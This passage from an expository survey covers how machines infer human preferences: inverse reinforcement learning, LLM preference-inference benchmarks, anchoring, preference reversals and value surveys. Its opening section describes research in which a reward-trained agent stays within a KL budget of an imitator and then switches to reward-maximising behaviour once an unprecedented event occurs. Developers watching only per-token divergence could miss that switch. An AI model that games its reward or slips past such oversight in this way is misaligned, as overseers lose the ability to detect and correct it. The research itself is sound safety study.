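Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem can be severe for an ideal Bayesian imitator, one that considers every computable model of the person and gives shorter programs more weight. For any model that has predicted the person well, there is another program that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then switches to getting as much reward as possible. The data fit both equally well, because the event hasn't happened yet. If the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits of code, the imitator gives the second program at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times as much weight as the original model.

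An agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue reward almost perfectly, with a total KL divergence of at most $\Delta$ bits. This holds however long the agent continues and however well the person would have behaved. If the switch takes 1,000 bits, the total divergence is about 693 nats, which averages less than 0.001 nats per token over a million tokens.

More training data hardly helps, because as the record grows, the simplest event that has yet to happen becomes more complicated more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

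The theorem shows that the agent's budget allows such a policy, but not that training will find it. The policy is harmful only if getting nearly all the reward requires bad behaviour, which Cohen and colleagues think is plausible for a very capable agent that could seize control of its own reward. Because real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available base model. Mixtral played a student and also served as the base policy for a teacher. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how positive another program rated the student's replies.

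With a total budget of 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated this silence as neutral, which earned half of the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its budget to start the silence and very little to continue it. With 10 nats, it managed this only part of the time. But 10 nats is still enough for the teacher to always do something that the base model would do in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

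In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent was silent at least as often, although the divergence per token was lower. Developers who watch only the average per token could therefore miss a complete change in behaviour. The experiment had only seven training runs, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned too little. A silent teacher is also far from catastrophic. But the experiment shows that a trained model can stay close to an imitator while behaving in a way that hardly anyone would.

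Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the base model with the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed, which asks for help when its leading models disagree. With high probability, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so a policy diverges from it at least as much as from the demonstrator. In the example of the angry client, one leading model that ruled out threats would be enough to prevent them, whatever the budget. The imitator's practical problems would remain, and Cohen and colleagues accept that keeping an agent from acting in radically inhuman ways could limit how far it surpasses people.

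## Experiments in which machines infer the goals behind choices

Theorems show which goals an observer could confuse, but not how often a working program confuses them. To measure that, most experimenters write a reward function for a simulated person, add a bias, and have a program infer the reward from the resulting choices. Others pick a goal and write a list of choices that fit it. Either way, they know the right answer and can score the program's answer against it.

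The weakness of this design is that simulated people have only the biases their programmers gave them. A program that can handle half a dozen of these may still fail with a real person, who has a mixture of biases, including some that psychologists haven't yet described.

### Temptation and false beliefs

An early program by Evans and colleagues models many possible agents, each with its own preferences, beliefs, level of random noise and strength of hyperbolic discounting. Some are naive and don't foresee that they will give in to temptation, while others are sophisticated and plan around it. The program uses Bayes' rule to work out which of these agents would probably have acted as the observed one did.

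In one test, the observed agent eats at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian café once. It takes a long route to the café that avoids passing a donut store. A program that does not model temptation infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the café trip as a random error. The program that models temptation gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café, since someone who simply liked donuts would have no reason to make the detour.

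Evans and colleagues compared this answer with the judgements of 50 people, 54% of whom thought the agent preferred the café. They count this as agreement, but the margin of error is 7 points either way, so the result is also consistent with an even split. A separate test with 120 people supports them better. These people had already seen the agent show a preference for the café, and they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation when it ended up at the donut store. Without any information about the agent's tastes or knowledge, both the program and other subjects more often suggested a false belief or a different preference.

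The program therefore interprets simple behaviour much as people do, but both could be wrong in the same way. Evans and colleagues made finding a better standard than human judgement a priority for later work.

### Learning the bias from data

Someone has to choose which biases such a program models, and a wrong choice can do harm. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. A program that models only hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that they can write it again.

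Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. Their simulated people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One person was perfectly rational, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive and one sophisticated), one saw only nearby rewards, and two misjudged the risk of slipping in the wrong direction. Each also had a version whose choices included random noise, making twelve in all. The experimenters modelled the planner with a neural network that predicted a policy from a reward function. They could also use the network to infer a reward function, by adjusting the reward until the predicted policy matched the observed one.

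The experimenters tested two ways of learning. In the first, they gave the network 7,000 policies together with the true rewards. The network learned the person's planner from these, then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 more policies. In the second, they gave the network no true rewards. They first trained it to plan like a perfectly rational agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.

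The score is the percentage of the attainable reward that an agent gets by optimising the inferred reward function. Averaging the results over the simulated people gives these figures:

| Method | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming perfect rationality | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assuming noisy rationality | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, learning from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
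| Network, starting from rationality and adjusting | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner, modelled on a rational agent | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming either kind of rationality, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit was small compared with the loss from using a network that only approximates planning. That is true for the people without noise, where an exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions scored 96 and the learned planners 87, but not for the people with noise, where the same exact planner did far worse than either learned one.

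When the second method did not start from rationality, its score fell from 86 to about 3, as one would expect if behaviour alone can't separate a planner from a reward. Yet the network without the rational start predicted behaviour better, so a developer who judged the two networks by their predictions would have picked the one whose inferred rewards were nearly useless. On new grids with the same rewards and different walls, the network without the rational start predicted 72% of the rational agent's actions, compared with 64% for the other network.

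Both methods also assume that a person plans the same way on every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have different habits and rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

### How much a wrong model of the person matters

A known bias can make goals easier to infer. Chan and colleagues gave their observer the exact bias of each simulated person and measured how much probability it assigned to the true reward. In 20 small random worlds, every type of bias except a distorted weighting of gains and losses had at least one setting at which the behaviour revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did.

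A driving simulation shows why. The driver had to merge into traffic and had one of four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, so the observer gave the true reward a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if the reward function put enough weight on speed, and merged otherwise. With this driver, the observer gave the true reward a probability of about 50% (a geometric average). Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

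This works only if the observer knows about the bias. When the observer assumed noisy rationality instead, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted agent walks to a small reward because it can't see a larger one further away, and the observer concludes that the small reward must be nearly as large as the distant one.

The dieter who discounts hyperbolically shows how quickly this kind of mistake can grow. Suppose an observer assumes noisy rationality with $\beta = 1$ and starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that the diet is worth 3 points more than the cake (which is true) and that the cake is worth 1 point more. If the dieter takes the slice on seven evenings out of ten, the observer will favour the false hypothesis by more than four million to one.

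However, an approximately correct model was often enough. In many cases, an observer given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did an observer that incorrectly modelled a person's short-sightedness as heavy discounting instead of a limited number of planning steps.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of how a person plans can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Their proof constructs a person who deviates from the model on exactly the actions that the observer happens to see, which real people are unlikely to do.

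They also prove a more encouraging result under an extra condition. Roughly, making an option more rewarding must never cause a person who already prefers it to switch to something else. This holds for many natural biases but not for all. If $\theta^*$ stands for the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ for the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ for the policy that the observer expects of someone with the true reward, then

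$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

where $c$ measures how sharply the behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. Halving the divergence between the person and the model of them therefore halves the limit on the squared error.

Their experiments followed this pattern in small grids and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to infer the pad's position from the way the craft flew. Some of the data came from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to copy these people's play, then changed the program's model of the player step by step from near-perfect play towards the copy. The error in the inferred position fell as the model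 became more accurate, and small errors in the model never produced large errors in the position.

This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a badly wrong reward, because that proof allows any reward function, including ones with huge shaping terms. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the program had to infer a single number, and their theorem assumes that the data would identify the true reward if the observer had the right planner. Their results are therefore good news for narrow tasks in which the possible goals are already known. Hong and colleagues also warn that some new environments amplify even small errors in a reward, so a nearly correct reward doesn't guarantee good behaviour everywhere.

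In all these simulations, the observer also knew what else the person could have done. In everyday life, an observer has to guess these alternatives, and a wrong guess can distort the inferred reward. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out that standard tests skip this step, and uses a language model to generate the alternatives an observer would have in mind.

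### Language models that recommend flights

Since 2024 researchers have also tested whether language models can infer preferences. In one series of experiments, the model acts as a travel assistant. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user is a program that gives each of these features a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and always picks the flight with the highest weighted sum.

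An ideal assistant can solve this task with Bayes' rule. It starts with every possible set of weights, at most 625, and after each round shifts probability towards the sets that best explain the user's choice. It then recommends the flight with the highest expected value. *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2024) found that Google's Gemma 2 did no better in later rounds than in earlier ones, so it was learning nothing useful from the user's choices.

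Training can largely correct this. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. This greatly improved the models' inferences, and the improvement carried over to new tasks.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared this training with the more obvious method of training on the user's actual choices. A version of Gemma 2 matched the ideal assistant's recommendations 84% of the time after training on those recommendations, and 69% of the time after training on the user's choices. Without either kind of training, it was close to the 33% expected from guessing. One likely reason for the gap between the two methods is that nobody could know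 the user's choice early in a conversation, so that choice teaches the model less about weighing evidence than the assistant's best guess does.

The two models also made different mistakes. When the model trained on the assistant was wrong, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%. For the other model, these figures were 48% and 26%. Tsvilodub and colleagues could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both networks. Transferring these estimates from the better model to the weaker one improved its recommendations, but not to the better model's level. The weaker model was therefore worse both at estimating preferences and at using its estimates.

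This is good evidence that a language model can learn to infer preferences when the planner is simple and known. These are small models from 2024, so their poor results without training are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The task also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because the simulated users have no biases. When Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced one of a user's choices with a random one, the trained models did about as well as before, but they did worse with three random choices.

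Language models can also take the place of the simulated person. This has the advantage that the experimenter doesn't write in their faults. But as with real people, nobody knows their true goals, so researchers can test an inferred goal only by checking whether it predicts further behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' answers to questions about what they prefer to estimate their preferences and decision errors together. It then compares the resulting predictions with what the models do in the last round of several games, when they have no later moves to plan for. In every game, all the models got higher payoffs for themselves than their answers had implied, so an observer who relied on those answers would have overestimated the models' generosity.

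### Values and surface features

In the flight task, each choice can help the assistant tell one set of preferences from another. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, designed a test in which the user's choices fit both main explanations equally well. They give the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. A health assistant should probably recommend other doctors who explain things well, but it might recommend only family doctors.

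The benchmark contains many cases like this. A user might repeatedly choose AI tools that avoid harm and write formally over tools that are fair and write informally. The language model reads 5, 20 or 40 of these choices, then predicts whether the same user would choose an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. Predicting the informal tool follows the user's apparent value, avoiding harm, rather than the surface feature, formal writing.

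The values come from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values. For the surface features, Ashkinaze and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest pairs of opposites and asked people to rate them. They kept 20 pairs that people considered shallow, widely applicable and roughly neutral, so that neither option seemed better. They set the choices in eight fields, including law, health care and finance. They tested each model on 400 combinations of values, features and fields, with three different numbers of examples for each combination and ten questions for each number, for a total of 12,000 questions.

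The nine models followed the value in 30% of cases on average, whereas random answers would give 50%. Scores ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did no better. In three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model followed the value more often, and the average gap was only 7 percentage points. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, so these scores may not apply to current models.

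At first sight, 30% looks like a failure to understand the user. But the user in the examples would have made exactly the same choices whether they cared about avoiding harm or about formal language. If $V$ is the hypothesis that the user follows the value, $S$ the hypothesis that they follow the surface feature, and $D$ the observed choices, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(V \mid D)}{P(S \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid V)}{P(D \mid S)} \times \frac{P(V)}{P(S)} = \frac{P(V)}{P(S)}$$

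because the two hypotheses make the choices equally likely. A model that reasons perfectly therefore ends up with the same odds it started with. The score measures what the model assumes about people before it sees any choices, and a low score is not an error of logic.

This also explains why more examples didn't help. The models followed the value in 31% of cases after 5 examples and in 30% after 20 or 40. That the score barely changed is also evidence against the objection that formal language is easier to spot than a concern about harm, so that a model that misread some of the values would find the surface feature a better fit. If that were the reason, the score should have fallen as the number of examples grew.

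Whether the models' assumption is a bad one depends on what we want from them. The question asks what the user would probably choose, and many people choose software for its style. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. To check that people can recognise the values, they told people which value a user preferred, and 91% of the answers correctly identified the option the user would choose. But they didn't ask people the ambiguous questions, so the check doesn't show that people would follow the value more often than the models did.

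For an assistant that acts on someone's behalf, however, one mistake is worse than the other. A user who cares about harm and gets a formal but harmful tool loses more than one who cares about style and gets a safe but informal tool. Preferring the value in such cases is a normative assumption that developers would have to supply.

Some other results are harder to explain by the models' initial assumptions. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to generalise from the underlying value, the average rose only to 33%. Here a low score does count as a failure, because the models had been told which hypothesis to use. They did well when the experimenters named the values, which suggests that they had trouble working out which value lay behind a series of choices. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the score to 25%, and their written reasoning often mentioned the surface features.

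Models followed tradition in 51% of cases and universalism in 42%, but were least likely to follow fidelity and self-improvement. They tended to follow values they rated as distinctive and unpopular, perhaps because an unusual value stands out more as an explanation of someone's choices.

Ashkinaze and colleagues describe their design as a worst case, since values and surface features rarely go together perfectly in ordinary life. If the user had once chosen an informal tool that avoided harm over a formal one that didn't, that would have been evidence that they cared about avoiding harm. An assistant that is unsure what a user cares about could offer them such a choice.

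## Experiments and surveys on how stable and how varied people's preferences are

A simulated person has a definite reward function because a programmer wrote one. Economists have usually assumed that real people also have a fixed set of preferences that explains their choices. If people don't, a machine with perfect data and the right planner could still find no such preferences, or could find ones that its own questions had created.

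### Prices and irrelevant numbers

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student was asked whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to be honest. On average, the fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay $56 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one.

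Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which a number someone has just considered pulls their later estimates towards it. The students may have been guessing what the products cost in shops, so the next experiment used something with no market price, an unpleasant high-pitched noise. The 132 participants heard it for 30 seconds. The experimenters then asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone later named the smallest payment they would accept for further noises. The first group wanted 40 cents on average and the second 60. The difference remained when they repeated the task nine times.

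The prices also rose with the length of the noise, averaging 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute across all participants. The ratios between these prices were much the same whatever number people had started with. An observer who saw only one group might take this pattern for a stable preference. The observer would be right that people dislike longer noises more, but the prices would partly reflect the first number people had heard.

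Ariely and colleagues explain this with the example of a shopper who has only a rough idea of what wine is worth to her. Any price from $5 to $30 seems acceptable for an ordinary bottle, and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. She would buy the ordinary bottle at $4 and refuse it at $35, but $25 is within her range, so something irrelevant can decide whether she buys. If she agrees to pay $25, she remembers that decision and makes later decisions consistent with it, for example by valuing the rare bottle at more than $25.

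If this explanation is right, the first number should matter more than later ones. To test this, the experimenters played 44 students three different noises, with the suggested payment rising from 10 to 90 cents for half of them and falling from 90 to 10 for the rest. By the third noise, everyone had heard the same three numbers. The students who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, and those who had started at 90 asked for 63, even though the first group had just heard 90 cents and the second had just heard 10.

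Many psychologists think people construct their preferences when asked, using whatever information is at hand, instead of recalling them. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample.

However, another of the noise experiments suggests that how people rank experiences is more stable than the prices they put on them. Students ranked five minutes of the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding the milk had gone off. Their social security numbers had affected the payment they asked for, but didn't affect this ranking. People may therefore know how unpleasant a noise is and lack only a fixed rate of exchange between noise and money. A machine would still need such rates to trade one thing against another.

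### Repeating the anchoring experiments

Later experiments mostly found weaker effects on prices. In the original study, the correlation between the social security number and the price ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 across products, with the keyboard highest. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides combined 53 studies in *Anchoring in Economics* (2020) and found an average correlation of 0.27, or 0.21 when the number was openly random. A correlation of 0.21 means the number accounts for about 4% of the variation in prices, compared with 27% for the keyboard.

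Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*. But Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argue in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that another attempted replication, reported as a failure, had results entirely consistent with the original.

In one of the largest single tests, at the University of Amsterdam, 316 people rolled a die to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then named their own lowest price. Those with above-average rolls asked for €6.07 on average and the others for €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the participants traded with one another, their prices moved towards those of their trading partners. This suggests they were responding to other people's opinions of the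 wine, which is more reasonable than responding to a die.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results, many of them about factual estimates, and reports a large average anchoring effect even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. But the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, so the claim that arbitrary digits can triple what people will pay has not held up as a general rule.

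### Preference reversals

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a different kind of inconsistency in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. In a pair that later experimenters used, the first gives 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, and the second gives 11 chances in 36 of winning $16. Anyone who doesn't win loses a small amount, so both bets are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked separately for the lowest price at which they would sell each. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 people did this every time they had chosen the safer bet.

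No single ranking of the bets fits both answers. If someone would sell the risky bet for $6 and the safe one for $4, and those prices are what the bets are worth to them, they should choose the risky bet. The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. A machine that learned from a person's choices would therefore infer the opposite preference from one that learned from the same person's prices.

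Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979, but the preference reversals remained when they paid people according to their decisions. The effect has replicated more reliably than random anchoring. But James Cox and Grether found in 1996 that reversals disappeared in a market with competition and repeated feedback, and later work found that other kinds of market experience create new inconsistencies.

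### Arguments about a rule of choice

In 1974, Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether people would agree on what they want if they thought harder about it. They used a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In it, one of a hundred numbered tickets will win, and people choose first between options A and B, then between options C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
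|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| B | Nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| C | £1 million | £1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | £5 million | Nothing |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option one picks. According to the sure-thing principle, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, people should ignore those tickets. What is left of the first pair is then identical to what is left of the second, so anyone who prefers A should prefer C. Many people choose A and D instead. If $u$ is the utility of a prize in millions, choosing A implies

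$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and choosing D implies the opposite.

Allais thought the choice of A and D reasonable, because it makes sense to keep a certain fortune but not to protect a small chance of one. He gave Savage a problem of this kind in Paris in 1952, and Savage broke his own rule. On reflection, Savage decided he had made a mistake and changed his answer.

Slovic and Tversky had subjects read an argument against whatever they had chosen and then choose again. Breaking the rule was still the most common response. This was weak evidence, with only 29 subjects and imaginary money, but researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. Sixty people broke the rule before reading the arguments and 61 did afterwards, though many had changed their minds. Thirty-two switched from breaking the rule to keeping it, and 33 switched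 the other way.

In a 2022 study, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people about the rule before they made any choices, and reached a different conclusion. Of their subjects, 83% wanted their choices to follow the rule, but three-quarters of that group then broke it. When shown the conflict, 34% of those who had broken the rule changed their choices and 16% gave up the rule. This supports Savage more than Allais, but it may also matter that the subjects first saw the rule stated abstractly, without a case like the one in the table that makes breaking it attractive.

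These results support the worry that the outcome of coherent extrapolated volition would depend on which arguments people happened to hear. Two people in the Osnabrück study who started with opposite choices could each have read a good argument for the other's choice and switched to it.

### How consistent people's choices are

Against all this, people who divide a budget between two goods usually behave almost as if they had a utility function. Few pass Afriat's test for such a function perfectly, so economists measure how badly they fail. The shopper in the earlier example spent £5 on one basket when another would have cost £4, and did the reverse the next week. Suppose we count a purchase as evidence of a preference only if the other basket would have cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the shopper spent:

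$$p_i \cdot x_j \le e\; p_i \cdot x_i$$

The shopper's choices contradict each other when $e = 1$, but the contradiction disappears when $e$ falls to 0.8. The consistency index is the highest value of $e$ that removes all contradictions, so this shopper's index is 0.8. The shopper behaves like someone with stable preferences who may waste up to 20% of their money on any purchase.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured this index for 1,182 members of a Dutch household panel. In each of 25 rounds, a person divided tokens between a blue and a red account by choosing a point on a line. The line set how much of one account they had to give up to get more of the other. Each account had an even chance of paying out. The average score was about 0.88, while random choices would score roughly 0.65.

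The index depends on the most serious contradictions, so a single careless choice can lower it a great deal, and a score of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the choices were rational. A random chooser scores well above zero, because many pairs of budgets give no opportunity for a contradiction. An average of 0.88 shows that most people's choices have a good deal of structure, but that few people's choices fit a utility function exactly.

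Scores varied widely within and between social groups. Choi and colleagues found that a person whose score was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, and the relation held after they allowed for income, education and other differences. They treat consistency as a sign of good decision-making. It may also partly result from schooling. In a randomised trial that Kim and colleagues published in 2018, secondary school girls in Malawi who had received a year's financial support for their education made more consistent choices four years later than girls who hadn't.

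But a person can be perfectly consistent and still choose badly. Someone who puts every token in the blue account gets a consistency score of 1, even in rounds where the red account would have paid twice as much with the same probability. Arbitrary preferences can also be consistent. Ariely and colleagues point out that a person who remembered their earlier choices and ranked options consistently would never contradict themselves, whatever determined the first choice. The budget experiments therefore don't conflict with the anchoring experiments. They show that a machine can usually find a utility function that nearly fits a person's choices in one session, but they don't show that the same function would fit next month.

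### Surveys of values

People's broader values, which psychologists study mainly with questionnaires, might be more stable than the prices they would pay for wine. Shalom Schwartz began with three needs that he thought every society must meet: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of groups. From these he derived ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

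He then checked the list against surveys. In his 1992 study, people in 20 countries rated 56 items, such as honesty, wealth and an exciting life, as guiding principles in their lives. The scale ran from −1, for things opposed to their values, to 7. A statistical program drew a map that placed two items close together if people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. In most samples, the items fell into regions that roughly matched the ten values.

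The regions formed a circle. People who care a lot about power also tend to care about achievement, which is next to it, and to care less about universalism, which is opposite. Two dimensions summarise the circle, one between openness to change and conservation, and the other between self-enhancement and concern for others. Schwartz regards the circle as continuous, so the number of values depends partly on where researchers draw the boundaries. In 2012 he and his colleagues divided it into 19 values.

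Rankings of values are surprisingly similar across countries. In 2001 Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared samples from more than 50 countries and found that benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually came at the top, with power, tradition and stimulation at the bottom. Ronald Fischer and Schwartz (2011) found that values vary much more among people within a country than between country averages, with conformity the main exception. An AI could therefore infer little about a user's values from nationality alone.

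People also largely agree on which of their wants count as values. Ashkinaze and colleagues gave raters definitions of deep values and shallow preferences and asked them to classify pairs of examples of each kind. Excluding undecided answers, 70% of the ratings matched the researchers' classification, rising to 90% for the values and just those preferences that the researchers later used.

Schwartz's surveys summarise people's values without specifying them, so they don't show that human values are simple, even though ten scores on a nine-point scale take only about 32 bits to record. The dieter may give benevolence a 6 and hedonism a 4, but a robot couldn't work out from those scores whether to hide the cake. In the same way, a wine guide can score every wine for sweetness, acidity and body, but nobody could make the wine from the scores. As with Frankena's list, most of the information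 is in what readers already know about each word. The surveys suggest only that a few numbers describe many of the differences between people who share that knowledge.

The surveys are more clearly relevant to fragility, because they give some support to the idea that people mostly share the same values but prioritise them differently. But a questionnaire can't measure a value it leaves out, and two people who both rate universalism highly may mean very different things by it.

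### Whether true preferences lie behind inconsistent choices

Economists who advise governments have to decide what to do when a person's choices conflict. One common answer, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman called purifying preferences, is to treat some choices as errors and work out what the person would have chosen without those errors. In inverse reinforcement learning terms, this means removing the planner's mistakes to recover the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems imply that this requires a normative assumption, and most economists who purify preferences assume that a person's true preferences are consistent.

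Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this assumption in 2016. Their main example is a cafeteria whose customers take more cake when it is at the front of the counter. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein had advised managers to arrange the food so as to make customers better off by the customers' own judgement. Infante and colleagues reply that customers may have no such judgement independent of the arrangement. Even a customer with full information and flawless reasoning might want cake more when she sees it first, because a craving isn't an error in reasoning. They accuse their opponents of imagining a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, without psychological evidence that this agent exists.

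Hausman answered that economists can purify preferences without assuming an inner agent. They can correct particular mistakes, such as false beliefs, and use what remains as evidence of what is good for a person. This works well for a dieter who wrongly thinks a friend's cake contains no sugar, because he would presumably agree that this was a mistake. It is harder to apply to a dieter who plans to decline the cake and then takes it, because someone has to decide whether the plan or the craving expresses his true preference.

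The Osnabrück experiment suggests that each side is right about some choices. People can break Savage's rule in the way Allais defended or in the opposite way, which nobody has defended. After hearing the arguments, 16 people switched from breaking it in the opposite way to keeping it, as if they had noticed an error, and only two made the reverse switch. But 31 people switched from keeping the rule to breaking it in Allais's way, about twice as many as the 16 who switched from Allais's way to keeping it, and this is hard to describe as people correcting errors.

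Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method in 2009. Roughly, they count one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however someone presents the choice. Suppose a shopper would pay up to $16 for a keyboard after hearing a low number and up to $56 after hearing a high one. Under this method, buying it for $10 is good for her and buying it for $60 is bad, but there is no answer at $30. The method avoids guessing at hidden preferences, but the more easily a person is influenced, the less guidance a machine would get.

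Sugden would stop trying to satisfy people's preferences and instead give them more opportunities, so that they can have whatever they turn out to want. A robot that followed this advice would leave both cake and fruit within a dieter's reach. Thaler and Sunstein reply that a cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter. The robot would also have to decide whether the dieter sees the cake or the fruit first.

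## Experiments with models built to copy people

A model built to copy people doesn't require their preferences to be consistent, because it can copy the inconsistencies too. Experimenters still have to decide what counts as a good copy, and the measures they use can give conflicting results.

The dieter takes the slice on 73% of evenings, so a program that always predicts this is right 73% of the time. A program that takes the slice at random on 73% of evenings matches the dieter's choice on only about 61% of all evenings ($0.73^2 + 0.27^2$), because it often lapses on the wrong ones. If experimenters count matching choices, they will rate the first program as the better copy, even though the second keeps to the diet as often as the dieter does.

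The ranking reverses if researchers compare how often each option occurs. A common measure is total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to agree. It is 0.27 for the program that always takes the slice and 0 for the other. Those who simulate surveys apply this measure to whole groups, ignoring who gave which answer. If half a town wants a new road, a simulated town can get a perfect score even if every simulated resident gives the opposite answer to the real one.

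Some people are also more predictable than others. To allow for this, researchers can ask each person the same questions twice and divide the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the model matches}}{\text{share of their own answers that the person repeats}}$$

If a person repeats 80% of their answers after two weeks and the model matches 68%, the score is 0.68/0.80 = 0.85. The model still gets 32% of the answers wrong. The score can also exceed 1. If the dieter's lapses are random, their choices in one month match those of the month before on about 61% of evenings. The program that always takes the slice would then score about 1.2, because it matches the dieter's choices more often than the dieter's own earlier choices do.

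Finally, judges can talk to a copy and say whether they think it is human. This tests whether the copy resembles people in general, but not whether it would make the same choices as any particular person.

### Chess players

Chess programs have beaten the best players for two decades, but they are poor at predicting the moves people will play. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) took the design of AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, and trained it on human games from the website Lichess instead. They made nine versions of the program, called Maia, each trained on 12 million games between players of similar strength. They tested every version on about 500,000 positions from each skill level, leaving out openings and moves made in a hurry.

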